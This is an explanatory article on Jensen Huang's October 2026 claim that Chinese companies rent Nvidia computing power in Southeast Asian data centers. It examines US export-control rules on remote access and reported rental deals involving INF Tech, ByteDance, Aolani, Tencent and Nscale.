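# Jensen Huang on Chinese firms renting AI computing power in Southeast Asian data centers

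## What Huang said, and the restrictions he was speaking about

Jensen Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, the American company that designs the chips used in most large AI systems. In October 2026 he reportedly said that Chinese companies still get the AI computing power they need, despite US restrictions, by renting it in Southeast Asian data centers. Since 2022 the United States has barred Nvidia from selling its best chips to China, hoping to slow Chinese progress in AI and its military uses. Huang's remark implies that the ban has largely failed.

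His exact words are unconfirmed, as are the day, the venue and the question he was answering. Nusca's *What Nvidia's CEO told Fortune about China* (2026) reports his views on the Chinese market and on competition from a mid-October interview with Fortune magazine, but does not mention Chinese firms renting chips abroad. Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO says ties with Megaspeed were normal* (2026), which covers a 29 October interview mainly about one of Nvidia's Singapore customers, does not mention renting either. EconoTimes' *Former Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says U.S.-China Dialogue Matters for AI Safety* (2026) covers a third October interview, in which he argued that Washington and Beijing should keep talking about AI safety. The remark is therefore a paraphrase, and its individual words are weak evidence of what he said. This applies especially to "need", because much of the remark's meaning depends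 on it.

### Chips and compute

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, and training it means repeatedly adjusting them until its output improves. Almost all of this work is multiplication and addition, and most of it can be done in parallel. An ordinary processor does a few calculations at a time, very fast, while a graphics processing unit, or GPU, does thousands at once. Nvidia first made GPUs for video games, and they turned out to be well suited to AI. Running a finished model takes the same kind of arithmetic. Each request needs only a small amount, but the total adds up across all users.

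Compute is the processing power that goes into both. For a training run, a simple product gives a fair estimate of it:

total operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed reached in practice × seconds

A developer with 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second (roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022), can perform about 10^25 operations by running them for 30 days at 40% of full speed. With slower chips, the developer can reach the same total by using more of them or running them longer, but this takes more electricity, and larger numbers of chips are harder to make work together. The total doesn't depend on who owns the chips or which country they are in, so an engineer in Hangzhou who logs in to 10,000 chips in Malaysia gets the same 10^25 operations as one whose chips are on site. Renting can therefore matter a great deal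 to a policy that controls the movement of hardware.

Press reports usually give compute as a number of chips, or in megawatts, the electrical power that a data center can supply to them.

An advanced AI chip is a processor powerful enough that US export controls require a licence to send it to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these controls. Nvidia's Hopper generation of chips includes the H100, the H200 and the weaker H20. Blackwell came next, and Rubin is the latest generation.

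Other companies also make AI chips, most notably Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and electronics group. Nvidia leads partly because its chips are fast and partly because developers are used to its hardware, having spent years writing software for it. eWeek's *Jensen Huang* (2026), an article about a television interview he gave that May, says that each customer who switches to Huawei's equipment makes it less certain that China will return to Nvidia. Huang relies heavily on this point when he argues publicly for selling to China.

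### What Washington barred, and what Beijing discouraged

The Biden administration imposed the first controls in October 2022. They covered chips that combined high processing speed with fast connections to other chips, because large training runs depend on both. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China with slower connections, but a further rule in October 2023 covered those too. The company then built the H20 to comply with the new limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration imposed a licence requirement on that chip as well.

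Huang was angry about the restrictions on the H20. He called China a $50 billion market that was now "effectively closed to U.S. industry", and said that Nvidia would write off several billion dollars of inventory it could neither sell nor rework (GamesBeat, *Nvidia CEO takes a shot at U.S. policy*). Washington relented on the H20 a few months later, but by then the Chinese government was discouraging companies from buying it. In October 2025, Huang put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at zero (Ma, 2025, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*). At the start of November, Hawkins and Xiao (2025) reported in *Nvidia chief still hopes to sell Blackwell chips to China* that he still wanted to sell Blackwell chips there.

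In December 2025, President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds. The H200 is one generation older than Blackwell, which remained off limits. Nusca notes that the decision followed months of lobbying by Huang, who had met Trump to discuss export controls only days earlier.

Very few H200s seem to have reached China under this arrangement. Pulse 2.0's *Nvidia* describes a point when Nvidia had its US licences but Chinese regulators had not yet approved the imports. In May 2026, eWeek described the exports as stalled. Bloomberg reported that at the end of October 2026 the licences had still not led to a material amount of shipments.

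Why they stalled matters for Huang's remark, and the explanations differ. eWeek partly attributed it to Huawei's rise as the supplier that Chinese firms turn to. Bloomberg pointed to Beijing, which has limited deliveries to build up its own chip industry, and Nusca likewise describes an official attempt to stop the big technology companies from buying Nvidia's products. Beijing's policy looks like the better explanation. The November reporting below shows that Chinese developers were looking for Nvidia chips to rent in other countries, which they would be unlikely to do if they simply preferred Huawei.

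In October 2026, a Chinese company that wanted Nvidia hardware faced obstacles from two governments. The United States would not let it buy Blackwell chips, and although it could in principle buy the H200, its own government obstructed the purchase. Renting avoided both obstacles, because the US controls mostly governed where a chip went, not who used it over a network, and a server in Malaysia never has to clear Chinese customs. "Despite US restrictions" is an incomplete description of what drove these companies abroad, because some of the demand for rented chips comes from Beijing's industrial policy.

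### What he had said before

Huang had been telling audiences since at least 2025 that China does not lack compute, but he has given different accounts of where it comes from.

In the statement on the H20, he said that China already had what it needed to train and deploy advanced models, with or without American chips. He went further in April 2026 on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, while discussing Claude Mythos, a model from the American developer Anthropic that had alarmed cybersecurity specialists. Huang said that the amount and type of compute behind it was "abundantly available in China", according to FinanceFeeds' *NVIDIA CEO Says China Possesses Sufficient Computing Power To Develop Mythos-Style AI*. He was talking about chips inside the country.

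In May, Huang told CNBC that Nvidia had "largely conceded" the Chinese market to Huawei. According to eWeek, he added that demand in China was "quite large", that Huawei was doing well and might have an extraordinary year ahead, and that investors should expect nothing from China. He had just visited the country with Trump, but the trip left it unclear whether Beijing would allow imports of the H200.

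By mid-October Huang's tone was warmer. He told Fortune that the opportunity in China was "large and growing", as the AI market was everywhere. He said Nvidia could be "of great service" to the country and could supply computing power important to its economy. He expected a "natural tension" between Washington and Beijing to last a long time. He still would not give shareholders a forecast of Chinese sales.

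These statements are easier to reconcile as advocacy than as descriptions of Chinese supply. Each time, Huang's message is that export controls cost Nvidia sales without depriving China of compute. But a company with plenty of suitable chips at home has little reason to look for more in Southeast Asia, so the April statement is hard to reconcile with the October remark. One possible explanation is that the April claim was about a single model. Training one system of a given quality takes a fixed amount of compute, and a country might have several times that amount while its companies still run short, since they also have to serve their users and train their next models.

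Huang's October remarks are in a similar tension with each other. Nvidia can only be of great service to China if Chinese companies want compute that they do not have. If renting already gave them everything they needed, sales in China would mostly replace sales to the data centers abroad. Huang could reasonably answer that the market is growing and that a supply that is adequate now will be too small next year, but then "the computing power they need" would refer only to their current needs.

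### Renting, and renting enough

In his October remark, Huang claimed that Chinese companies rent compute in Southeast Asia and that this meets their needs. The evidence for one claim is much stronger than for the other.

Chinese firms' renting of computing power abroad is well established. In mid-November, the Korean journalist 황 (2026) described in *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다…동남아 AIDC '대출 리스크' 부상* how a company connects from China over the internet to servers abroad and trains its models on them instead of bringing the chips home. The Financial Times had reported the practice a year earlier. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported on 12 November 2026, citing three people familiar with the matter, that Chinese AI companies were trying to rent more Nvidia capacity outside China because they feared Washington would soon restrict it. Ben's Bites' *Sources*,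 in a one-line summary of a Wall Street Journal report, says they are also seeking access to Rubin chips in the Middle East.

The same summary gives a reason to doubt that they can rent enough. Zhipu, a Chinese model developer, and Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, were warning of a widening gap with the United States, where richer competitors were first in line for Rubin. Companies that look for compute abroad and still expect to fall behind probably don't have enough.

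A Chinese developer may have enough compute to train a good model and sell it to customers, but far too little to match what the leading American laboratories use. Huang's remark is plausible if he meant only that Chinese developers can train and sell good models. If he meant that they can match the American laboratories' compute, Zhipu and Alibaba, which are in a position to know, appear to disagree with him.

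Other evidence from November is harder to interpret. The rush that AsiaOne reported might mean that companies were short of chips, or only that they wanted to sign contracts before access was restricted. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that the US government then introduced a rule restricting this access, and that Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, joined Alibaba in warning of delays and possible cuts to expansion plans. Their warnings show that overseas compute was important to them, but not that it was sufficient.

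If Chinese companies can rent all the computing power they need abroad, the controls on sales achieve very little, and Washington can either drop them or extend them to rental. Huang's argument for more sales to China requires something close to this. If the companies rent abroad and still don't have enough, the controls are slowing them down, though rental reduces the effect.

### Nvidia's interest

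Huang has a large financial stake in the answer. He valued the Chinese market at $50 billion when the H20 ban closed it, and Nvidia had once held nearly all of it. The company has left China out of its revenue forecasts since August 2025, so any sales there would add to what investors expect. Its ambitions there also extend to CPUs, the general-purpose processors that work alongside GPUs. Asked whether Nvidia's long-term forecast for the CPU market included China, Huang replied that he would think so, Pulse 2.0 reported.

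Nvidia does not depend on China for survival. Its revenue rose 85% in a year, from $44.06 billion to $81.62 billion, with almost nothing from sales of advanced AI chips in China, according to results eWeek cited in May 2026. Huang defends selling there by arguing that American customers already get the best chips first and in the largest numbers, and that Nvidia should compete for the rest of the world on America's behalf.

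Huang's motives are harder to judge because Nvidia also profits when Chinese firms rent. When a data center in Malaysia buys Blackwell chips to serve a Chinese tenant, Nvidia has made the sale. The company had opposed extending the controls to overseas data centers, according to reporting by The Information that 황 cites. Huang's October remark was therefore risky. It supports the argument that restrictions on sales are futile, but anyone in Washington who wants tighter restrictions could also learn from it where to apply them. A purely calculating executive might have kept quiet about Southeast Asia, which is some reason to take his claim about renting at face value. It is much weaker support for his claim that renting is enough, which is the part that serves Nvidia's case.

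Huang is well placed to know where his chips are. Nvidia deals with the companies that install them, and he told Bloomberg that it had "counted every one" of its GPUs at Megaspeed, the Singapore customer under scrutiny. But his record on the subject is mixed. Harper (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang admits AI chips were diverted to China* that by 2 December 2026, some weeks after his brief resignation, Huang had conceded under oath to US lawmakers that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, which he had earlier denied. Diversion means moving the hardware itself, which is different from renting it, but the reversal is still a reason to seek independent confirmation of his broad claims about who has access to Nvidia's products.

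In The Straits Times' *Everything Jensen Huang said about China is out the window* (2026), published on 10 November, the columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote that ordinary self-interest had once been enough to explain his advocacy. She thought the explanation had become murkier after reports of his relationship with a woman whom US intelligence officials suspected of spying for China. That suspicion remains unproven, and it has no bearing on whether what he said about rented chips is true. His position on sales did not change, and on 2 December ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) described him as "standing firm".

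## How a Chinese company rents chips abroad, and why US rules allowed it

The renting Huang described is an ordinary commercial arrangement involving at least four companies, and usually only the last in the chain is Chinese. The economist Garcia Herrero (2026) wrote in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that Chinese firms dominate the market for rented compute in Southeast Asia. US rules mostly let them rent until November 2026, for reasons that go back to a 2009 BIS letter.

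### From Nvidia to the customer

Nvidia sells its chips to a server maker, which builds them into racks (cabinets of linked computers that share power and cooling). The server maker sells the racks to a cloud provider that has no Chinese parent company. The provider installs them in a data center, for example in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. The provider may own the building or pay an operator for space, electricity and cooling.

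The Chinese customer signs a contract to rent a set number of chips for a fixed term. Providers often want that contract before they order the hardware, because the chips are expensive and lose value when newer ones come out. Once the servers are running, the provider gives the customer accounts on them. The customer's engineers upload their training data, start the training run from their own offices, and either copy the finished model home or leave it on the servers to answer users' requests.

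Distance is a small obstacle to training a model abroad. A training set of 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models read, takes up about 60 terabytes. The Jakarta Post's *Pioneer in Indonesia, Indosat collaborates with NVIDIA for sovereign AI infrastructure* (2024) describes data centers with internet connections of up to 400 gigabits a second. The whole set would arrive in 20 minutes at that speed, or in about 13 hours at a fortieth of that speed. A finished model made up of a trillion numbers, stored at two bytes each, takes up only 2 terabytes.

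| Stage | Who owns the chips | Who controls access | Who is likely to know the end user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia sells to the server maker | The server maker, after the sale | The server maker | Nvidia knows its buyer, and perhaps the buyer's customer |
| The server maker sells to the cloud provider | The cloud provider | The cloud provider | The server maker, if it helped to find the tenant |
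| The racks go into a data center | The cloud provider | The provider runs the accounts; the operator controls the building and the power | The operator may know only the provider |
| The Chinese customer rents them | Still the cloud provider | The provider grants access; the customer chooses what to run | The provider knows who signed the contract |

US export law depends heavily on what each company knows, and a provider may know little beyond who signed the contract. If it rents out whole machines, it can measure how much electricity they use but can see little of the work they are doing. It might not know whether the customer is training a model for itself or for someone else, such as an arms manufacturer.

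### Exporting a chip and using one

The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces, apply to commodities, software and technology. A company may need a licence to export an item from the United States, to re-export it from one foreign country to another, or to transfer it to a new user or a new use within a country. The export of a server to Johor happens on delivery, and a customer who logs in from Hangzhou a year later uses the server without moving it.

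BIS took this position in January 2009, long before anyone rented chips to train large models. A company had asked how the regulations applied to cloud computing. BIS (2009) replied in an advisory opinion, a letter that answers such questions, that the service of providing computing capacity was not subject to the regulations because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". A provider therefore had no duty to ask about a customer's nationality. It also did not normally count as the exporter of the customer's results, which today would include a trained model. BIS referred to that conclusion in a 2014 letter about software that customers use online without downloading it.

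The 2009 opinion had exceptions for weapons. Americans needed a licence to provide a service they knew would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. "Knowledge" in these regulations includes being aware that something is highly probable.

The opinion fits modern AI rentals less well than the business it was written about. The company that requested it had described a pooled system, in which software assigned each job to whatever machines were free and the provider could not see what its customers were running. A Chinese developer that rents particular racks for years under its own name is in a different position, and BIS warned that different facts might lead to different obligations. Providers still had a good argument, because the opinion's central point, that a service is not a shipment, doesn't depend on pooling.

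BIS can restrict remote use when a shipment needs a licence or relies on a formal exception to one, because it can then attach conditions about who may use the equipment afterwards. The 2009 opinion discusses an exception for computers that barred nationals of five countries, including Iran and North Korea, from using them even over a network. The terms for chip exports to China published in the Federal Register (2026) in January also required the recipient to screen its customers and prevent unauthorized remote access. But under the rules BIS was enforcing, a shipment to a Malaysian or Indonesian buyer generally needed no licence, so there was no licence or exception to attach such conditions to.

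### The headquarters test

The October 2022 controls applied to chips going to China, so a Chinese company could still have them delivered to a subsidiary in Singapore. BIS closed that route a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November 2023 and restricted sales based on the buyer's corporate parent as well as the destination. According to BIS's announcement, sellers anywhere in the world needed a licence to sell controlled chips to a company if it or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. These countries are called "Country Group D:5" in the regulations.

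The 2023 rule also set out how BIS would judge license applications. BIS would presume denial for shipments to China. For the other countries newly covered by the controls, it would presume approval unless the buyer had a Chinese parent company.

The rules also covered chips shipped straight from the factory in Taiwan. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over some goods made abroad with American technology. According to *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, a law firm's summary, the 2023 changes extended that authority worldwide for advanced chips going "to or for" a company with a Chinese parent.

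Suppose two companies order identical servers for the same data centre in Johor. One is the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese internet group, so its supplier needs a licence, which BIS will probably refuse. The other is owned by Malaysian investors, so its supplier doesn't need a licence. If the Malaysian-owned company then rents all its servers to the Chinese group, the group can use computing power that its subsidiary probably could not have bought. This is the main reason Chinese firms rent American chips abroad instead of owning them.

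BIS considered cloud computing when it wrote the test. According to another law firm's summary, Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), the test was meant to stop companies from setting up servers in other countries so that firms headquartered in China could keep training AI models. But it covered such servers only when the Chinese firm acquired them. Renting from an independent provider was a known gap. The law firm Baker McKenzie noted at the time that BIS had not fully addressed cloud access for developing AI models and was asking for public comments on it by 18 December 2023. That request suggests BIS did not already consider such rentals illegal.

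### The Diffusion Rule and the guidance that followed it

In its last days, the Biden administration responded with BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published on 15 January 2025 and usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule revised the controls on advanced chips and added a control on the weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) of certain closed models. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the result as a worldwide licensing system with tiers of countries. Under the rule, a chip shipment to Malaysia could need a licence even if the buyer had no Chinese connection.

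It also dealt with renting. A summary on JD Supra, which publishes law firms' notes to clients, lists the United States and 17 partners, including Japan, Taiwan and Britain but no Southeast Asian country, as eligible for easier treatment. For some shipments, the buyer had to certify that it would not transfer the chips outside those places, "including through the provision of Infrastructure-as-a-Service", which means renting out raw computing capacity. BIS had held in 2009 that providing a service was not an export, but here it grouped rental with physical transfer, at least in what buyers had to certify.

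For large orders, BIS wanted the certification before anything shipped. The threshold was a cumulative "total processing performance" of 253 million. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of roughly 16,000. The threshold therefore equals about 16,000 H100s.

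Companies were supposed to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 May 2025. Three days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*, which mentions considerable opposition from US allies. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* reports that Under Secretary Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's BIS, told the bureau not to enforce it.

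Despite the announcement, the rule stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it in November 2026 and noted that the government had never enforced it. Until then, sellers to Southeast Asia relied on the government's word that it would not enforce the licence requirement. Morrison Foerster add that it was unclear whether the parts of the rule that only restated older BIS guidance were still valid.

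The day after the announcement, BIS published guidance on the same subject. BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) warned that three activities might need a licence:

- supplying advanced chips to a cloud provider, knowing that it will use them to train AI models for a party with its headquarters in China or another embargoed country;
- transferring chips that a provider already has, knowing that they will serve the same purpose;
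- as an American person or company, giving any support or doing any work, knowing that it may assist such training.

A condition at the top limits the whole list to cases where there is knowledge that the model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Training a shopping assistant or a medical model for a Chinese company did not meet this condition. Without it, the list would seem to cover most rentals to Chinese developers. The statement also covered only training, not running finished models, although a military user might care more about running them.

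Even with that condition, the guidance made the business riskier. The regulations define a transfer within a country as a change in end use or end user, and the guidance applied the term to chips already in a provider's data center. This comes close to treating a new rental customer as a new recipient of the hardware, which is hard to reconcile with the 2009 opinion. BIS also warned companies against deliberately avoiding knowledge, and said it might put a foreign company on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist, for training models that could support such uses, even if the company had broken no rule.

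Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* notes that such guidance is not regulation, though it raises the standard of checking the government expects. A careful provider would therefore have asked its Chinese customers what they were training and for whom. If they described a plausible civilian use and the provider had no reason to doubt them, the guidance did not clearly instruct it to turn them away.

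Little changed for more than a year. At the end of August 2026, Wang (2026) reported in *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers* that the US government was still only considering whether to extend its restrictions from shipping chips to using them remotely.

### The INF Tech deal

In 2025, the Wall Street Journal traced one of these rentals from end to end. The customer was INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that develops AI for finance and health care. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* describes the investigation in some detail, and PC Gamer's *how 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell AI chips made their way to China* adds a few facts about ownership.

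Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a server maker in California. Aivres sold 32 racks of Nvidia's GB200 servers to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecommunications company, for about $100 million. Each rack holds 72 Blackwell chips, so Indosat bought 2,304 chips and paid about $43,000 for each, including the rest of the server. Neither account gives the rent that INF agreed to pay.

According to the Journal's sources, Aivres found INF as a client for Indosat, which went ahead with the order once INF had signed. INF's founder, Qi Yuan, is an American citizen born in China who also heads the AI institute at Fudan University in Shanghai. Representatives of the university reportedly took part in the negotiations, though only INF signed the contract. By October 2025 the servers were at Indosat's site in Jakarta, for use from China. PC Gamer incorrectly describes the servers themselves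 as having made their way to China.

This installation is small compared with those of the big American developers, but still useful. A Blackwell chip of this type performs about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% of full speed, 2,304 of them would take about 50 days to perform 10^25 operations.

Most of the deal looks lawful under the rules that BIS was enforcing at the time. The first sale was between two companies in the United States. Indosat has no Chinese parent, and BIS was not yet enforcing a licence requirement for Indonesia. Indosat, INF and Fudan were not on the Entity List. Once the servers were in Jakarta, Indosat could rely on the 2009 opinion that renting out capacity is not an export. Tom's Hardware reports that lawyers considered the arrangement completely legal.

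Aivres's ownership may be a complication. PC Gamer reports that a third of Aivres's parent belongs to Inspur, a Chinese company that the US government blacklisted in 2023 over alleged work on military supercomputers. Tom's Hardware is more cautious, noting that Aivres does not disclose its ownership. A one-third stake would not obviously make Inspur the ultimate parent, and Aivres was passing the servers on to an Indonesian buyer anyway. The connection may justify scrutiny, but it does not by itself show a breach.

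There are two better grounds for doubt. The first is that the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement was still in the regulations when the servers were installed. If enforced, the rule would have let BIS refuse a licence or set conditions, so it could have prevented the deal, though not with the certainty Tom's Hardware suggests. The government had publicly said it would not enforce the rule, which made a prosecution on this ground unlikely, but Aivres and Indosat had only that official announcement to rely on because the rule had not been repealed.

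The other question is whether servers bought to fill one Chinese company's order were destined for that company under the wording of the 2023 rule. Indosat bought, owned and kept the servers, so on a narrow reading they were not. But it ordered them for INF, so on a broad reading the headquarters test already applied. BIS used broader language in November 2026, when it described the existing requirement as covering chips exported "for" entities with a Chinese parent. Morrison Foerster warns that the document contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legality of earlier rentals to such companies.

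The narrow reading is better supported. In the same document, BIS called its restriction on remote access a "new control" and a "logical extension" of the old ones, and in its press release, BIS (2026), it spoke of bringing remote access further into line with the controls on physical shipment. These descriptions would make little sense if the old controls had already covered renting. The argument is strongest for a provider that buys servers before finding tenants, and weaker for a deal like this one, where the seller recruited the Chinese tenant before the Indonesian company had bought anything.

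Without a licence, other versions of the deal would clearly have broken the rules. INF could not have bought the racks itself, even through a subsidiary in Jakarta, and Indosat could not have sent them on to Shanghai. Aivres could not have supplied them knowing that INF would use them to train models for Chinese military intelligence. Aivres had found the customer and could hardly have claimed not to know who it was, so on this point the legality of the sale depended on what Aivres knew about INF's plans. As an American, Qi would also have been personally bound by the restrictions on supporting such work, which apply to Americans wherever they are.

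There is no public evidence of any of this. INF told the Journal that it does no research with military applications and complies with US export controls. Nvidia said its compliance team had evaluated and cleared its partners before they received shipments. Indosat's chief executive, Vikram Sinha, said all foreign customers, whether American or Chinese, go through the same regulation, and Indosat supports those that clear it.

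Critics of such deals answer that Beijing can compel any Chinese company to cooperate with the state, even one that now does only civilian work. The 2025 rules were poorly suited to that concern because they depended on what the companies in the chain knew. If an honest civilian startup later received a government order, it would have had strong reason to hide it from the Jakarta company renting it the chips.

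## The companies and deals that reporting has named

INF Tech's deal for 2,304 chips in Jakarta is small for the region. The largest customers that reporters have named are Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. They rent chips from little-known cloud providers, and ByteDance also appears to lease a lot of data center space for ordinary servers. Cloud providers announce how many chips they have but rarely name their customers, so the names come mostly from newspapers' anonymous sources.

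### Training models abroad

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in data centers across Southeast Asia. The Irish Times republished the article in full as *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). Alibaba's Qwen models and ByteDance's Doubao models were both among the best in the world that year. The Financial Times' sources, two unnamed people with direct knowledge of the matter, said training abroad had increased steadily since April 2025, when Washington restricted the H20.

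According to people familiar with the practice, the Chinese companies typically signed leases for data centers that non-Chinese companies owned and operated. A Singapore-based operator, also unnamed, called the region "an obvious choice" because it had the best chips and the arrangement was legal. Alibaba and ByteDance did not respond to the newspaper, and Nvidia declined to comment. The article gives no chip count and names no provider or site, so it is good evidence of the practice but not of its scale.

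Alibaba nearly confirmed that it depends on such capacity when it warned of delays after the US rule of November 2026. AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) reported on 2 December, citing four people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to domestic alternatives. It added that the new restrictions threatened a key source of the companies' processing power.

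Chinese technology companies may not take private data out of the country, according to industry insiders quoted by The Irish Times, so they must do any training that customises a model on a Chinese client's records in China. Companies were also increasingly using domestic chips to run finished models. DeepSeek, a developer known for cheap and capable models, was training in China on Nvidia chips it had bought before the bans, and Huawei had engineers stationed at DeepSeek's headquarters. The Information later reported that DeepSeek was also using smuggled Blackwell chips, which would be diversion rather than rental.

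### ByteDance's cluster in Malaysia

The Wall Street Journal published the most detailed report on a large customer on 12 March 2026. According to Tanna and Christy's summary for Reuters that day, ByteDance was working with a company called Aolani Cloud to install about 500 Blackwell systems in Malaysia. These are racks like INF's and contain about 36,000 chips in total, nearly 16 times as many as INF rents. People familiar with the matter told the Journal they expected the hardware to cost more than $2.5 billion.

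Aolani would own and operate the chips. The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* reports that a group of investors, including the Singapore venture-capital firm K3 Ventures, set up Aolani in late 2023 with a holding company in the Cayman Islands. Aolani had been leasing servers with H100 chips to ByteDance in Malaysia since February 2025. Its servers came from Aivres, the company that sold INF's racks to Indosat, according to The Standard's *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips, WSJ reports*. That article describes the deployment as a plan that might not go through.

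It was unclear who would pay for the servers. An Aolani spokesman told the Journal that the company was operating with about $100 million of hardware. The plan called for roughly 25 times as much. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* mentions reports of initial payments, but not where the money came from. If ByteDance advanced it, Aolani would still formally own the servers, but a Chinese company would have paid for servers ordered on its behalf. That would strengthen the argument that the 2023 headquarters test already covered the sale.

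Aolani told the Journal that it fully complied with export controls and that its customers neither owned the chips nor had any claim over them. It told Reuters that it aimed to serve multiple companies across Asia and the world. ByteDance did not immediately respond to Reuters. Nvidia argued that the export rules are designed to allow clouds outside restricted countries, and that winning their business would bring tens of billions of dollars to the United States. It also repeated that it vets its cloud partners.

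Tom's Hardware took Nvidia's answer to mean that it had no objection to the deal, and added that BIS was "on board". The evidence for both claims is thin, because Nvidia was describing how it treats cloud providers in general and the article quotes nobody from BIS. Shipments to Malaysia typically needed no licence, as the article notes, so BIS may never have had to decide anything about this deal.

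ByteDance reportedly wanted the chips for AI research outside China and for its customers abroad. This is plausible, because the company earns about a quarter of its revenue outside China and has AI teams in Singapore, San Jose and Seattle. The Financial Times described a broader purpose, reporting that ByteDance was training its main models in the region. The same machines can do both jobs, and Aolani might be unable to tell which one ByteDance was using them for.

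### Checking the report against Aolani's figures

Aolani has since published figures that can be used to check the Journal's. Aolani (2026) announced a "strategic compute collaboration" with Nvidia on 21 September 2026. The company expected to deploy 22,000 Blackwell Ultra chips, an improved version of Blackwell, at two sites in Malaysia and the Philippines in early 2027. These would bring its total to more than 48,000 chips, and the agreement would bring its capacity to more than 100 megawatts.

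A week later, YCO Cloud (2026), Aolani's partner in the Philippines, announced that the first phase there would have more than 10,000 chips and start in the first quarter of 2027. YCO supplies the site and local expertise, and Aolani supplies and operates the chips. The intended users YCO listed include Philippine government bodies, companies and startups, and "global AI native companies", which could include Chinese developers but does not refer to them specifically.

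If the rest of Aolani's chips are in Malaysia, it would have about 38,000 there. The power figures give a similar estimate. A hundred megawatts for 48,000 chips is about 2 kilowatts per chip, including everything else in the racks and building. Xinhua's *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (2026) puts Aolani's 2026 commitments in Malaysia at about 80 megawatts, enough for about 38,000 chips at that rate. The Journal's sources gave a figure of 36,000 chips for ByteDance alone.

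The match does not identify the customer. The company described its users as AI developers, businesses, startups and institutions across Southeast Asia. Its September agreement also covers Blackwell Ultra chips, while the Journal described the earlier B200. The 22,000 chips had yet to arrive.

Aolani's growth since March is better evidence that a large order went ahead. Excluding the 22,000 chips, the September total still implies about 26,000. At the price Indosat paid for INF's servers, Aolani's $100 million of hardware in March would have been about 2,300 chips, so it seems to have installed or ordered more than 20,000 in six months. In July, *Aolani & Rafay deploy NVIDIA DSX OS on GB200 NVL72* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that Aolani was putting new management software on racks of the same model as those in the ByteDance plan. The software can divide the hardware among several customers,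 which is consistent with Aolani's claim to serve more than one. The Journal was probably right about the size of the project, but its anonymous sources are the only direct evidence that the chips are for ByteDance.

Aolani said the September agreement included a "revenue-sharing and credit-support model" that would let it expand without tying up much of its own capital. Credit support usually means that a stronger company guarantees some of a weaker company's obligations so that banks will lend to the weaker one. Nvidia appears to be the guarantor here and to receive part of the rent in return. If so, Nvidia earns money from Aolani's rentals as well as from selling the chips, and loses some if the customers leave.

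In October Aolani announced that it had signed letters of intent for another 500 megawatts in Malaysia, Xinhua reported. This capacity would start operating in the second half of 2027 and bring the company's planned total there to as much as 580 megawatts. Letters of intent are usually not binding. Aolani also announced the plan before the US rule of November 2026, so it reflects the demand the company expected while renting was still largely unrestricted.

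### Indonesia, and a Norwegian comparison

The Journal had also reported that ByteDance was discussing renting over 7,000 B200 chips at one site in Indonesia, according to The Decoder. It is unclear whether ByteDance signed a deal.

On 1 December, EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026) reported that Tencent planned to lease capacity at an Indonesian site run by Nscale, a British cloud provider, in a deal involving about 6,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The information comes from the Financial Times. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026) attributes the Tencent deal to the newspaper's unnamed sources and labels the story a rumour. Strictly, "GB300" is the name of a module with two Blackwell Ultra processors, so the deal could involve 6,000 or 12,000 processors. The $3 billion in both titles covers Nscale's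 agreements with all its Chinese customers, including ByteDance, rather than the Indonesian deal alone. Those agreements are at different stages.

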